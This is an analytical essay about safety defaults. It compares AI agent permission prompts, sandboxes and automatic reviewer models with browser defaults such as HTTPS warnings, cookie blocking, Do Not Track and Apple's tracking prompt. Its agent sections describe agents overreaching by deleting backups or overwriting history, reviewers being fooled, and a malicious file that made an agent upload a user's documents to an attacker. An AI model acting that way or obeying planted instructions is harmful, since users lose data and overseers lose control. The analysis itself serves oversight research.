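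A request to run a command is harder to judge than a plan. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the request gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" doesn't show what the script contains. In 80 reports, the user had switched to automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session.

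Reviewing the finished code doesn't make up for this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that an agent's actions may have effects that never appear in the code it produces. A developer could read every line of a new feature and not discover that the agent had deleted a backup while writing it.

Frequent permission requests also drive people to settings that are worse than a moderate default. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off entirely. About half of its terminal users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. OpenAI found that a sizeable minority of its own staff similarly let Codex run any command that begins with "python".

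This is the strongest reason not to turn on a strict default too early. If Chrome had warned about every HTTP page in 2015, many people would have looked up how to turn the warnings off, and they would have been unprotected later, when warnings had become rare.

### Sandboxes and automatic reviewers

AI companies have found two ways to reduce the number of permission requests. One is to run the agent in a sandbox, where it can act without asking. When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, requests fell by 84%, according to its *How we contain Claude across products*. Once someone has chosen the sandbox's limits, the operating system enforces them, so the protection doesn't depend on anyone's judgement.

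The other way, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, is to let a second model answer the remaining requests. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review, because reading changes nothing and developers can usually undo an edit. For most other actions, the reviewing model receives what the user typed and the commands the agent wants to run. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the web pages and files the agent has read, which might contain an attacker's instructions.

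The review has two stages. A quick check flags anything suspicious, including 8.5% of harmless actions. The model then reasons through only the flagged actions, which cuts wrongful blocks to 0.4%. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to decide.

In March, this system missed 17% of the 52 overreaching actions Anthropic had collected from its employees' real sessions. With so few examples, the true rate could easily be half or nearly double that. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let the system overwrite the project's history.

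Wang and colleagues argued that this sort of error won't disappear as models improve, because the conversation lacks the necessary information. If the user never said whether to delete the old branches on the shared server, a more capable reviewer can't find out by rereading the conversation. They also warned that an attacker who can fool the agent may be able to fool the reviewer as well. They concluded that a human must remain the final authority, and noted that none of the 21 products relied on a model alone.

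The experiment with paid testers counts against that conclusion. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), while the testers blocked 143. Of the 116 commands auto mode missed, the testers caught six. Adding a tired human reviewer after auto mode would therefore have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point. Asking users about every command is a bad way to find out what they want, though Wang and colleagues may be right that only the user knows.

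Anthropic was more cautious about auto mode in March than in August. In March it wrote that auto mode was clearly better for people who had switched off the checks, but arguably worse for anyone who reviewed every action carefully. It still recommends human review for important changes to live systems. The new default makes sense if few users review actions carefully, and the approval rates suggest that few do.

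### A week of requests

OpenAI has published figures that allow a comparison with Chrome. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar automatic reviewer for Codex and gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval, but the automatic reviewer approved 713 and refused only seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

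If a developer's agents take 10,000 actions in a five-day week, the developer would get 144 manual requests a day. The 10,000 figure is an assumption, but the result fits Anthropic's remark that its users faced dozens or hundreds of such decisions a day.

| Arrangement | Questions the user sees in a week |
|---|---|
| The agent asks before every action | 10,000 |
| The agent asks only when it needs to leave the sandbox | 720 |
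| A second model answers first | 3 |
| Chrome's HTTP warnings, for nearly 95% of desktop users | 0 |

With the sandbox alone, the developer gets a question about every three minutes of an eight-hour day. At ten seconds each, answering them takes two hours a week. With the automatic reviewer, the developer gets three questions, which is few enough to read but would still put them among the 1% of Chrome users who see the most warnings.

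The safety estimate is rougher. Suppose the automatic reviewer was right to refuse all seven actions a week. If people catch between 5% and 17% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, a developer working alone would have stopped between one every three weeks and one a week. In OpenAI's tests on invented cases of overreach, the reviewer caught about 90%. At that rate, a reviewer that stopped seven dangerous actions a week would also have let one through about every nine days, without warning the developer.

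Chrome and the agents reached similar numbers in different ways. Chrome's warnings became rare because most websites adopted HTTPS, whereas an agent's questions to users become rare because a reviewer model answers them, and the 720 risky moments still occur. Chrome's test for HTTPS is also exact, while the reviewer's judgments are estimates. Trębacz and colleagues say their system shouldn't be treated as a guarantee and isn't designed to catch a model that deliberately hides what it is doing.

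### Two defaults that people fought

Some safety defaults fail because people won't tolerate them, however well they work. The best-known case is the American seat-belt interlock, which kept most new cars of the 1974 model year from starting unless the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. The system could mistake a bag of groceries or a dog for an unbelted passenger. Belt use rose, but Congress received more angry letters. In October 1974 it barred regulators from requiring the interlock and limited the reminder buzzer to eight seconds.

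The interlock broke the rule that exceptions should be rare. Most Americans didn't wear seat belts at the time, so it interrupted most drivers on every trip and didn't let them continue unbelted. Ten years later New York became the first state to require seat belt use, and the habit spread without a device that disabled the car.

OpenAI faced a smaller backlash in September 2025. ChatGPT had begun switching models for messages on sensitive or emotional subjects, even when the user had chosen a particular model, such as GPT-4o, which many people liked for its warmth. Subscribers noticed the change in tone and complained that OpenAI was treating adults like children and not giving them what they had paid for. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, replied that the switch was temporary and applied message by message, and that ChatGPT would name the model if asked.

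Much of the anger was about how OpenAI made the change. Chrome shows a warning that explains the problem before the page loads, and lets people continue. ChatGPT switched models without a notice in the conversation, and users couldn't decline. A notice would have been easy for OpenAI to add. Letting users override the switch is harder to justify, because a person in a crisis may be the most eager to return to the more agreeable model. A user who continues past an HTTP warning usually wants to read a page, and the danger comes from somebody else.

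The complaints don't show how often the switch was wrong, because people it helped had no reason to post about it and people who never triggered it didn't know it existed. But if the system often mistook ordinary sadness or fiction for a crisis, explaining it better wouldn't have been enough. It would have had the same problem as the seat-belt interlock, which mistook groceries for an unbelted passenger.

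### Making exceptions rare for agents

An automatic reviewer hides most of the questions from users. Developers could also build agents that raise fewer questions, which would be closer to what happened on the web.

The most promising way to avoid overwhelming users is to make more actions reversible. Claude Code can edit project files without asking because developers keep earlier versions. If deleted files went to a recoverable store, or emails were held for ten minutes before being sent, the agent could take those actions without asking too. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends that agents at least make clear which actions a user can undo. Some actions, such as publishing a password, can never be made reversible.

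Limiting an agent's access also reduces the number of permission prompts users see. Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for office work, runs its code inside a separate virtual computer that can access only the folders the user has chosen, and one option lets it change files there but not delete them. Anthropic chose a fixed boundary because office workers can't reasonably judge shell commands. Research by Pirch and colleagues supports enforcing such limits in the operating system. In all four OpenClaw-style agents they tested, the code that controlled file access ran with the same privileges as the code that handled incoming text, so an attacker who compromised one could reach the other.

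A list of approved addresses isn't enough to set a safe boundary. Cowork's list included Anthropic's servers, because it can't work without them. A researcher outside the company showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload a user's documents to those servers, but into the attacker's account. The transfer went through because the address was approved. Anthropic now also checks whose account the request belongs to. A browser that exempts 192.168.0.1 takes a much smaller risk, because an outsider can do little with a router's settings page.

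Asking fewer, larger questions would help with whatever remains. People already argue with an agent's plan, so an agent could ask about the plan once and ask again only when it needs to depart from it. Asking users to write their own rules in advance seems less useful. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. The rules they wrote blocked less overreach than approving each action or leaving the review to a model.

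Agents could let approvals expire almost exactly as Chrome does. Chrome's approval covers a single site and expires after two weeks without a visit. A user who clicks "don't ask again" in a coding agent may permit a whole class of commands indefinitely. Wang and colleagues found that only two of the 21 products, Cursor and OpenClaw, offered any way to reduce permissions. Salerno and colleagues add that a run of approvals may reflect fatigue, so an agent shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference. An approval that covered one command in one project, and expired when the developer stopped using it, would add a few questions a month and close many of the security gaps that tired users have opened.

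## When the safer default costs the company that sets it

An agent that asks fewer and better questions is safer and more pleasant to use, so its developer has a commercial reason to build it. Other safer defaults lose the developer money or customers. The history of HTTPS is little help with those, because penalising insecure sites in Chrome cost Google almost nothing. Tracking protection is a better comparison, because the same browser makers set those defaults in the same years, and the safer setting threatened the advertising business that funds Chrome.

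### How Safari and Firefox blocked tracking cookies

A third-party cookie comes from a domain other than the one the user is visiting, usually because the page contains something from another company. Suppose an online shoe shop and a news site both load adverts from the same advertising company. When someone looks at boots on the shop's site, the advertising company stores a cookie with an identifying number in their browser. When the same person opens the news site, the browser sends that number back to the company, which can then show them an advert for the boots. Across thousands of sites, the company can build a detailed record of what the person reads and buys.

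Safari first restricted third-party cookies in 2003, according to Wilander's *Privacy Features in WebKit*. A third party could set a cookie only if the browser already held one from it. In 2017 Safari began deleting the cookies of companies it identified as trackers, and in March 2020 Apple blocked all third-party cookies by default. WebKit's *Full Third-Party Cookie Blocking and More* points out that this was a smaller change than it seemed, because Safari already blocked most of them.

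In 2013, Mozilla planned to copy Safari's 2003 rule, but shelved the plan when tests showed that the rule blocked some harmless cookies and missed some trackers. According to Mozilla's *Firefox rolls out Total Cookie Protection by default to more users worldwide*, Firefox added optional tracking protection in 2015, for private windows only, and began to block known trackers for everyone in September 2019. A tracker could evade the blocklist by moving to a new domain, so Mozilla later gave each website a separate "cookie jar". The advertising company can still set a cookie on the shoe shop's website, but it can't read that cookie from the news site.

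Just before the 2019 change, over 20% of Firefox users had the protection on, according to a Mozilla statement quoted by PerformanceIN. Many of them had never chosen it, because Mozilla had turned it on for new users in June.

Blocking cookies cost publishers and advertising companies money, but Apple and Mozilla gave up little income. Apple earns most of its money from devices and services. Google also paid it about $20 billion in 2022 to be Safari's default search engine, but blocking cookies hardly threatened that payment because search adverts depend mainly on what people type. Mozilla got most of its income from a similar deal with Google.

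### Chrome's retreat

Google announced in January 2020 that it would follow. Chromium Blog's *Building a more private web* (2020) set out a plan to remove third-party cookies within two years, once replacements called the Privacy Sandbox met the needs of users, publishers and advertisers. One replacement, Topics, let advertisers see a person's general interests but not the browsing history behind them. When Safari's full block arrived two months after the announcement, Daring Fireball's *Safari Now Has Full Third-Party Cookie Blocking* (2020) remarked that Google could do the same long before 2022 "if they really wanted to".

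| Date | Google's plan for third-party cookies in Chrome |
|---|---|
| January 2020 | Remove them within two years |
| June 2021 | Remove them by late 2023 |
| July 2022 | Start removing them in the second half of 2024 |
| April 2024 | Start in early 2025, if the British competition regulator agreed |
| July 2024 | Keep them, but ask every user to choose |
| April 2025 | Keep them, and don't ask |
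| October 2025 | Retire most of the replacement tools as well |

Chrome users can still block third-party cookies in the browser's privacy settings, as InternetUA's *У Chrome можна вимкнути активність у вебі та блокувати сторонні cookie* (October 2026) explains. Chrome blocks them by default only in Incognito, its private browsing mode.

Google originally argued that if browsers simply blocked third-party cookies, advertisers would turn to fingerprinting, which identifies a browser by its particular combination of settings and hardware. Users can delete a cookie but can't easily change a fingerprint. Google had also suggested that some tracking was compatible with how the web was meant to work. Princeton CITP's *Deconstructing Google's excuses on tracking protection* replied that the people who wrote the first cookie specification had expected browsers to block third-party cookies. The worry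 about fingerprinting is more reasonable, but it was a weak reason to keep the cookies because advertisers can fingerprint people even when cookies are allowed.

### What removal would have cost

Estimates of the loss to publishers vary a good deal.

| Source | What it measured | Effect of losing the cookies |
|---|---|---|
| Ravichandran and Korula | Average revenue of 500 leading publishers in Google's 2019 experiment | 52% lower |
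| CMA | Publisher revenue per advert shown in 2024 tests, with the replacement tools available | About 30% lower |
| Boston University | Publisher revenue in the same Google-run experiment | About 35% lower, and 66% lower in the EU |
| Kircher and colleagues | Publisher revenue per advert on iPhones after Apple's block | Lower for a while, then recovered |

The 52% figure comes from *Effect of disabling third-party cookies on publisher revenue* (2019) by Ravichandran and Korula, who worked on Google's advertising products. Several major publishers told Digiday that people had misapplied the figure, but agreed that losing cookies would hurt.

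The later tests had an outside supervisor, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Google switched off the cookies for about 1% of Chrome browsers, gave some of those browsers the replacement tools, and compared them with ordinary ones. CMA's *Testing of Google’s Privacy Sandbox proposals* (2025) summarises the results from Google and from other companies. Boston University's *Should You Accept Internet Cookies?* describes an academic analysis that used data from Raptive, a company that manages adverts for publishers. (The research had funding from the Center for Industry Self-Regulation.)

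Google and the academics disagree about how much of the lost revenue the tools recovered. On Google's larger advertising platform for publishers, revenue per advert fell by 27% with the tools and by about 40% without them, so the tools recovered about a third of the loss. The Boston researchers found that the tools recovered 4%. Google's own products had presumably adopted the tools more thoroughly than other companies' products had, which may explain much of the gap.

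Kircher, Grossman and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Interventions and Publishers’ Revenues*, studied a longer period. They sampled 100,000 adverts a month from early 2020 to autumn 2021 and compared iPhones with Android phones. Apple blocked the cookies in every iPhone browser from September 2020. Revenue per advert on iPhones fell and then recovered. The researchers think the industry found other ways to track people, which is roughly what Google had predicted. They measured revenue per advert, so they can't say what happened to publishers' total income.

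Removing the cookies from Chrome might have turned out worse than Apple's block. After that block, advertisers paid more for a time to reach people on desktop computers. If Chrome had removed the cookies too, advertisers would have had few people left to track. Kircher and colleagues note that other studies found lasting damage where a restriction left advertisers with no unprotected group to switch to.

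Google's own losses would have been proportionally smaller. Its tests implied that search advertising revenue would fall by up to 10% and YouTube advertising revenue by 10% to 20%. Google earned about $198 billion from search adverts and $36 billion from YouTube adverts in 2024. If half of that came through Chrome, which is a guess, and the losses were in the middle of those ranges, Google would have lost almost $8 billion a year, or about 2% of its parent company's revenue.

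### Other explanations for the reversal

The CMA (2025) recounts its fear that, without the cookies, Google would go on tracking people through its own services while its rivals lost their main means of doing so. The replacements would also have moved important parts of the advertising market inside Chrome, under Google's control. In Google's test, its advertising platform for publishers showed about 9% more adverts on browsers without the cookies, although the CMA gave this result little weight because few rivals were using the new tools at the time. Google could have lost revenue and still come out ahead of its competitors, so we can't simply conclude that it kept the cookies to protect that revenue.

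From February 2022, Google had to consult the CMA on the design and couldn't favour its own advertising business. Fortune (2024) links the regulator's objections to the delay that followed that summer. The CMA still had concerns when Google proposed to let users choose. On 17 April 2025, a US court ruled that Google had illegally monopolised parts of the online advertising market, so it would have been a bad time to announce a change that hurt rival advertising companies. Google dropped the user-choice proposal too five days later.

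The replacements had also failed. In *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*, Chavez (2025) gave low adoption as a reason for retiring them. Six months earlier, in *Next steps for Privacy Sandbox and tracking protections in Chrome*, Chavez (2025) had attributed the decision to keep the cookies to disagreement among publishers, advertisers and regulators, and to changes in technology and law.

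Nobody outside Google can say how much each of these mattered. But the regulator's objection and the lost revenue both arose because Google makes a browser and also sells adverts. A browser maker with no advertising business would have lost nothing by removing the cookies, and the CMA would have had little reason to object. A large AI company could be in the same position if it imposed a safety rule on the businesses that use its models while also competing with them.

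### Do Not Track

Do Not Track shows what happens when a default depends on the cooperation of companies that would lose money from it. It is a signal that a browser sends with every request to tell a website that the user doesn't want to be tracked. Firefox added it as an option in 2011. In February 2012 the Digital Advertising Alliance, which represents the main American advertising groups, promised at a White House event to honour the signal when users had chosen to send it.

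In May 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the Do Not Track signal by default. The Digital Advertising Alliance responded in October that its members didn't have to honour a signal that a browser maker had switched on, and Yahoo said it would ignore the signal from Microsoft's browser. Microsoft dropped the default in 2015, and the group writing the Do Not Track standard closed in 2019. According to InternetUA, Chrome still offers the setting, and websites can ignore it.

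The advertisers had a fair point that a default doesn't show what a particular user wants. But keeping their promise cost them little only while few people used the setting. If most people had turned it on by hand, honouring it would have cost as much as honouring the default, and it's hard to believe the advertisers would have kept their promise. Microsoft didn't pay for its default either. It later said in its privacy statement that its own online services didn't respond to the signal.

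A newer signal, Global Privacy Control, works in much the same way, but California law requires businesses to treat it as a valid request not to sell or share the user's data. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case that included a claim that it had ignored the signal. Another California law requires browsers to offer such a signal from January 2027. Google has been preparing a switch for it in Chrome. The switch will probably appear only where the law requires it, according to Cubbins (2026) in *Chrome’s GPC privacy toggle will seemingly only show up where required*, and users there will still have to turn it on.

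### App Tracking Transparency

Apple could limit tracking on the iPhone without advertisers' cooperation. Since April 2021, its App Tracking Transparency policy has required apps to ask permission, through a prompt Apple designed, before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites. If a user says no, the app can't access the identifying number that advertisers relied on.

Most people refused tracking when asked, though estimates of how many agreed differ depending on who was counted. In the first weeks, the analytics company Flurry found that only about 4% of American users allowed tracking. AppsFlyer, which measures advertising, found that people agreed about 40% of the time when an app showed them the prompt.

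Other companies bore the cost of this change. Facebook's owner, Meta, told investors in February 2022 that it would cost the company about $10 billion that year, or roughly 8% of its 2021 revenue. Kircher and colleagues cite an estimate that app developers' revenue per advert fell by 20%.

Apple had its own advertising business, which used a separate, gentler prompt. The blogger Nick Heer, quoted in Tsai's *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany* (2026), noticed that Apple put the option to refuse at the top of the prompt for other companies' apps and at the bottom of its own. France and Italy fined Apple over the system in 2025. In August 2026 Germany's competition authority also found that Apple had treated its own apps more favourably (Reuters, *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says*).

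Apple agreed to redesign the prompt. PPC Land (2026) reports that Apple will remove the warning hand and the word "tracking", and give developers up to 4,000 characters to explain why they want the data. The commitments last seven years. The German advertising association ZAW (2026) thinks the finding also gives companies grounds to sue Apple for damages, but ZAW's own members would receive that money.

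Ordinary iPhone users were probably better off with Apple's prompt. But Apple set a stricter rule for its competitors than for itself, and regulators took five years to do much about it.

### Anthropic's training default

In August 2025, Anthropic made a default less protective when it decided to train on consumers' conversations unless they objected. Until then, it had generally trained only on conversations that users sent as feedback or that its safety systems flagged. The new terms covered free and paid personal accounts. Existing users saw a notice with a large "Accept" button and, below it, a smaller switch to allow training, which was already on. They had until 8 October to decide. If they left the switch on, Anthropic could keep the data for five years instead of 30 days.

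Anthropic's stated reason was that real conversations would improve its models' coding and reasoning, and would help its safety systems catch misuse without flagging harmless requests. These benefits are real, and some are for safety, but they don't explain why the switch had to start on. Anthropic could have made people choose with neither option preselected, much as Apple requires app developers to do.

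Anthropic would have received far less data if its switch had not been on by default. Only 0.7% of Firefox users opted in to sharing usage statistics. Estimates of how many people agreed to Apple's prompt, which they must answer, range from 4% to 40%. Anthropic seems not to have published how many people left its switch on, but the share is probably well above those for Firefox and Apple because the answer was preselected.

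The change didn't apply to businesses, governments or schools, or to developers who rent the models. OpenAI had made the same division in March 2023, when it stopped training on developers' data by default, having previously used it unless they objected, but kept training on consumer ChatGPT conversations unless the user opted out. Data from both groups is valuable, but only business and institutional customers could make the AI companies give it up. A company's lawyers read the terms, and it can take a large contract elsewhere, while someone who uses a chatbot for recipes does neither.

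### OpenAI's model router

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began choosing a model for each message automatically. A router sent simple questions to a fast model and harder ones to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering and makes fewer mistakes. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to the $20 Plus plan.

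Almost nobody on the free plan had chosen the better model when they had to do it manually. From September, OpenAI also used the router as a safety default of sorts, sending sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which it considered more reliable at following its safety rules.

In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching free users and those on Go, its cheapest paid plan, to a reasoning model. They got the fast model unless they selected reasoning themselves. More expensive plans kept the automatic switching. OpenAI presented the change as giving people more control. *Wired* reported that automatic switching had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day, apparently because they disliked waiting, and that reasoning models cost more to run.

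The more careful default lost OpenAI money and users, and it lasted four months for the people who paid least. Those losses may not fully explain why it ended, since the fast model had improved in the meantime. Someone asking for a birthday message can also reasonably want an answer in two seconds.

### GPT-4o's removal and return

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. It wanted a simpler product with one main model, and it considered GPT-5 better. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5 gave fewer sycophantic answers, which agree with or praise the user regardless of merit. On a test designed to provoke such answers, the rate fell from 14.5% to under 6%.

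Many users hated the change, and some described GPT-4o as a friend. Within a day, Altman promised to bring it back for subscribers and admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much some of the model's qualities mattered to people. GPT-5 stayed the default, and only paying customers could switch back to GPT-4o.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates demand, because only paying users could choose it. If roughly one user in twenty paid, as press reports suggested, about 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o were doing so. By then several families had sued OpenAI over suicides and breakdowns that they linked to the model. OpenAI didn't mention the lawsuits when it explained the retirement, but they made the model riskier to keep, and the company had less to lose by removing it than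 it had in August.

### The argument from who pays

These cases suggest an argument about AI defaults in general:

1. Companies readily adopt a safer default when somebody else bears the cost.
2. Many safety defaults in AI would cost the company that sets them.
3. Companies rarely accept such a cost unless law, liability or customers push them to.
4. So the path HTTPS took will stall for these defaults until one of those pressures appears.

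People who make this argument often leave out its third step, which is that companies won't set a safer default if it hurts their business. If companies sometimes do, the conclusion doesn't follow.

### Are companies quick to act when others pay?

Apple's record best supports the idea that companies adopt safer defaults more readily when the burden falls on others. Apple blocked other companies' cookies and restricted their tracking. Chrome's treatment of insecure websites also fits, as does Microsoft's promotion of a Do Not Track signal that its own services ignored.

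Companies can be slow to adopt a safer default even when it mainly burdens others. Mozilla had no advertising business to protect in 2013, but it took six more years to block trackers by default. Chrome waited until October 2026 to warn everyone about HTTP. Mozilla and Google both worried about annoying their own users, who may notice the problems a default causes for others.

The company also needs the power to enforce its choice, because shifting the cost to others achieves little if they can refuse. Microsoft could send a signal but couldn't make websites obey it, whereas Apple could withhold the identifying number.

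### How many AI defaults cost the developer?

Not training on conversations by default clearly hurts the company, because it gives up data. Reasoning by default uses more computing power and seems to drive some users away. A less flattering model, approval prompts and wrongful refusals can also lose the company subscribers.

But engineering can reduce some of these costs, as it did for Anthropic's classifiers. Defaults that become less costly this way may spread much as HTTPS did.

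The remaining costs come mostly from giving up users' data, attention and attachment. Engineers made encryption cheaper, but they can't make a conversation less valuable as training data in the same way. Google spent six years trying to replace tracking cookies without reducing anyone's revenue, but its replacement never gained wide enough adoption. Some AI companies may find a substitute for users' conversations, such as examples written by other models, but they will still have an incentive to collect both.

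### Costly defaults that companies adopted anyway

There are more of these than the argument would lead one to expect.

| Default | What the company gave up | Pressure on the company |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's free HTTPS, 2014 | A reason for customers to pay | None from law or lawsuits |
| OpenAI's exclusion of developers' data from training, 2023 | Training data | Business customers |
| OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering GPT-4o update, April 2025 | A version that users liked in tests | Public ridicule |
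| Anthropic's weapons filters on Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Computing and some legitimate requests | Its own published policy |
| Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s, 2025 | Its teenage users | Lawsuits and a new state law |

The argument fits business customers and teenagers' families well, since the customers created demand and the families sued. It fits the flattering update less clearly. OpenAI had tested the update against the previous version on a small group of users, who seemed to like it, but withdrew it within days of its wide release. By then, complaints and jokes about ChatGPT's praise had spread quickly, and ridicule can drive customers away just as inconvenience can.

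Anthropic's filters are the strongest example of a company adopting a safer default at its own expense. The company turned on its classifiers for Claude Opus 4 before it had established that the model was dangerous enough for its own policy to require them. The classifiers were still expensive to run, no law specifically required them, and probably few customers had asked for them. Two months later, OpenAI introduced comparable protections against biological weapons for its ChatGPT agent.

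Liability is probably part of the explanation too, because a company whose model helped somebody build a weapon might not survive. But if any conceivable lawsuit or embarrassment counts as pressure, the third step can't be wrong, and the argument can't predict which defaults will stall, which it must do to be useful.

Companies seem willing to pay for a safer default when the harm would be sudden, severe and easy to trace to them. They seem much less willing when the harm is spread thinly over many people who may never notice it, such as a loss of privacy or a growing reliance on a flattering chatbot. Anthropic's record fits this pattern well. Within about three months, it adopted expensive weapons filters and preselected the option that lets it train on consumers' chats.

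### What law, liability and customers could change

Law would probably have the most effect on defaults for training data. In 2019 the EU's highest court ruled that a box ticked in advance isn't valid consent to storing cookies. A similar rule for AI training would have required Anthropic to set its switch to "off" by default or ask a neutral question. But European privacy law lets companies rely on grounds other than consent, so the ruling doesn't settle the matter for chatbots. California's law on browser signals is also limited, because it requires a switch but doesn't regulate the default setting.

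Liability works better for cases like GPT-4o, where a court can examine one person's conversations and consider whether the company should have acted. But it works slowly and only after someone has been harmed. It also does little for people whose losses are too small to be worth suing over.

Consumers have pushed both for and against safer defaults. But they made OpenAI restore a more flattering model, and they seem to have preferred quick answers to careful ones. When a safer default is slower or less agreeable, more customer demand may make companies less likely to offer it. Business customers have pushed for safer defaults more reliably, because the person who signs the contract isn't usually the one waiting for the answer and will be blamed if confidential data leaks. AI companies already don't train on business customers' data by default, so extending that default to everyone else would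 take hardly any engineering.
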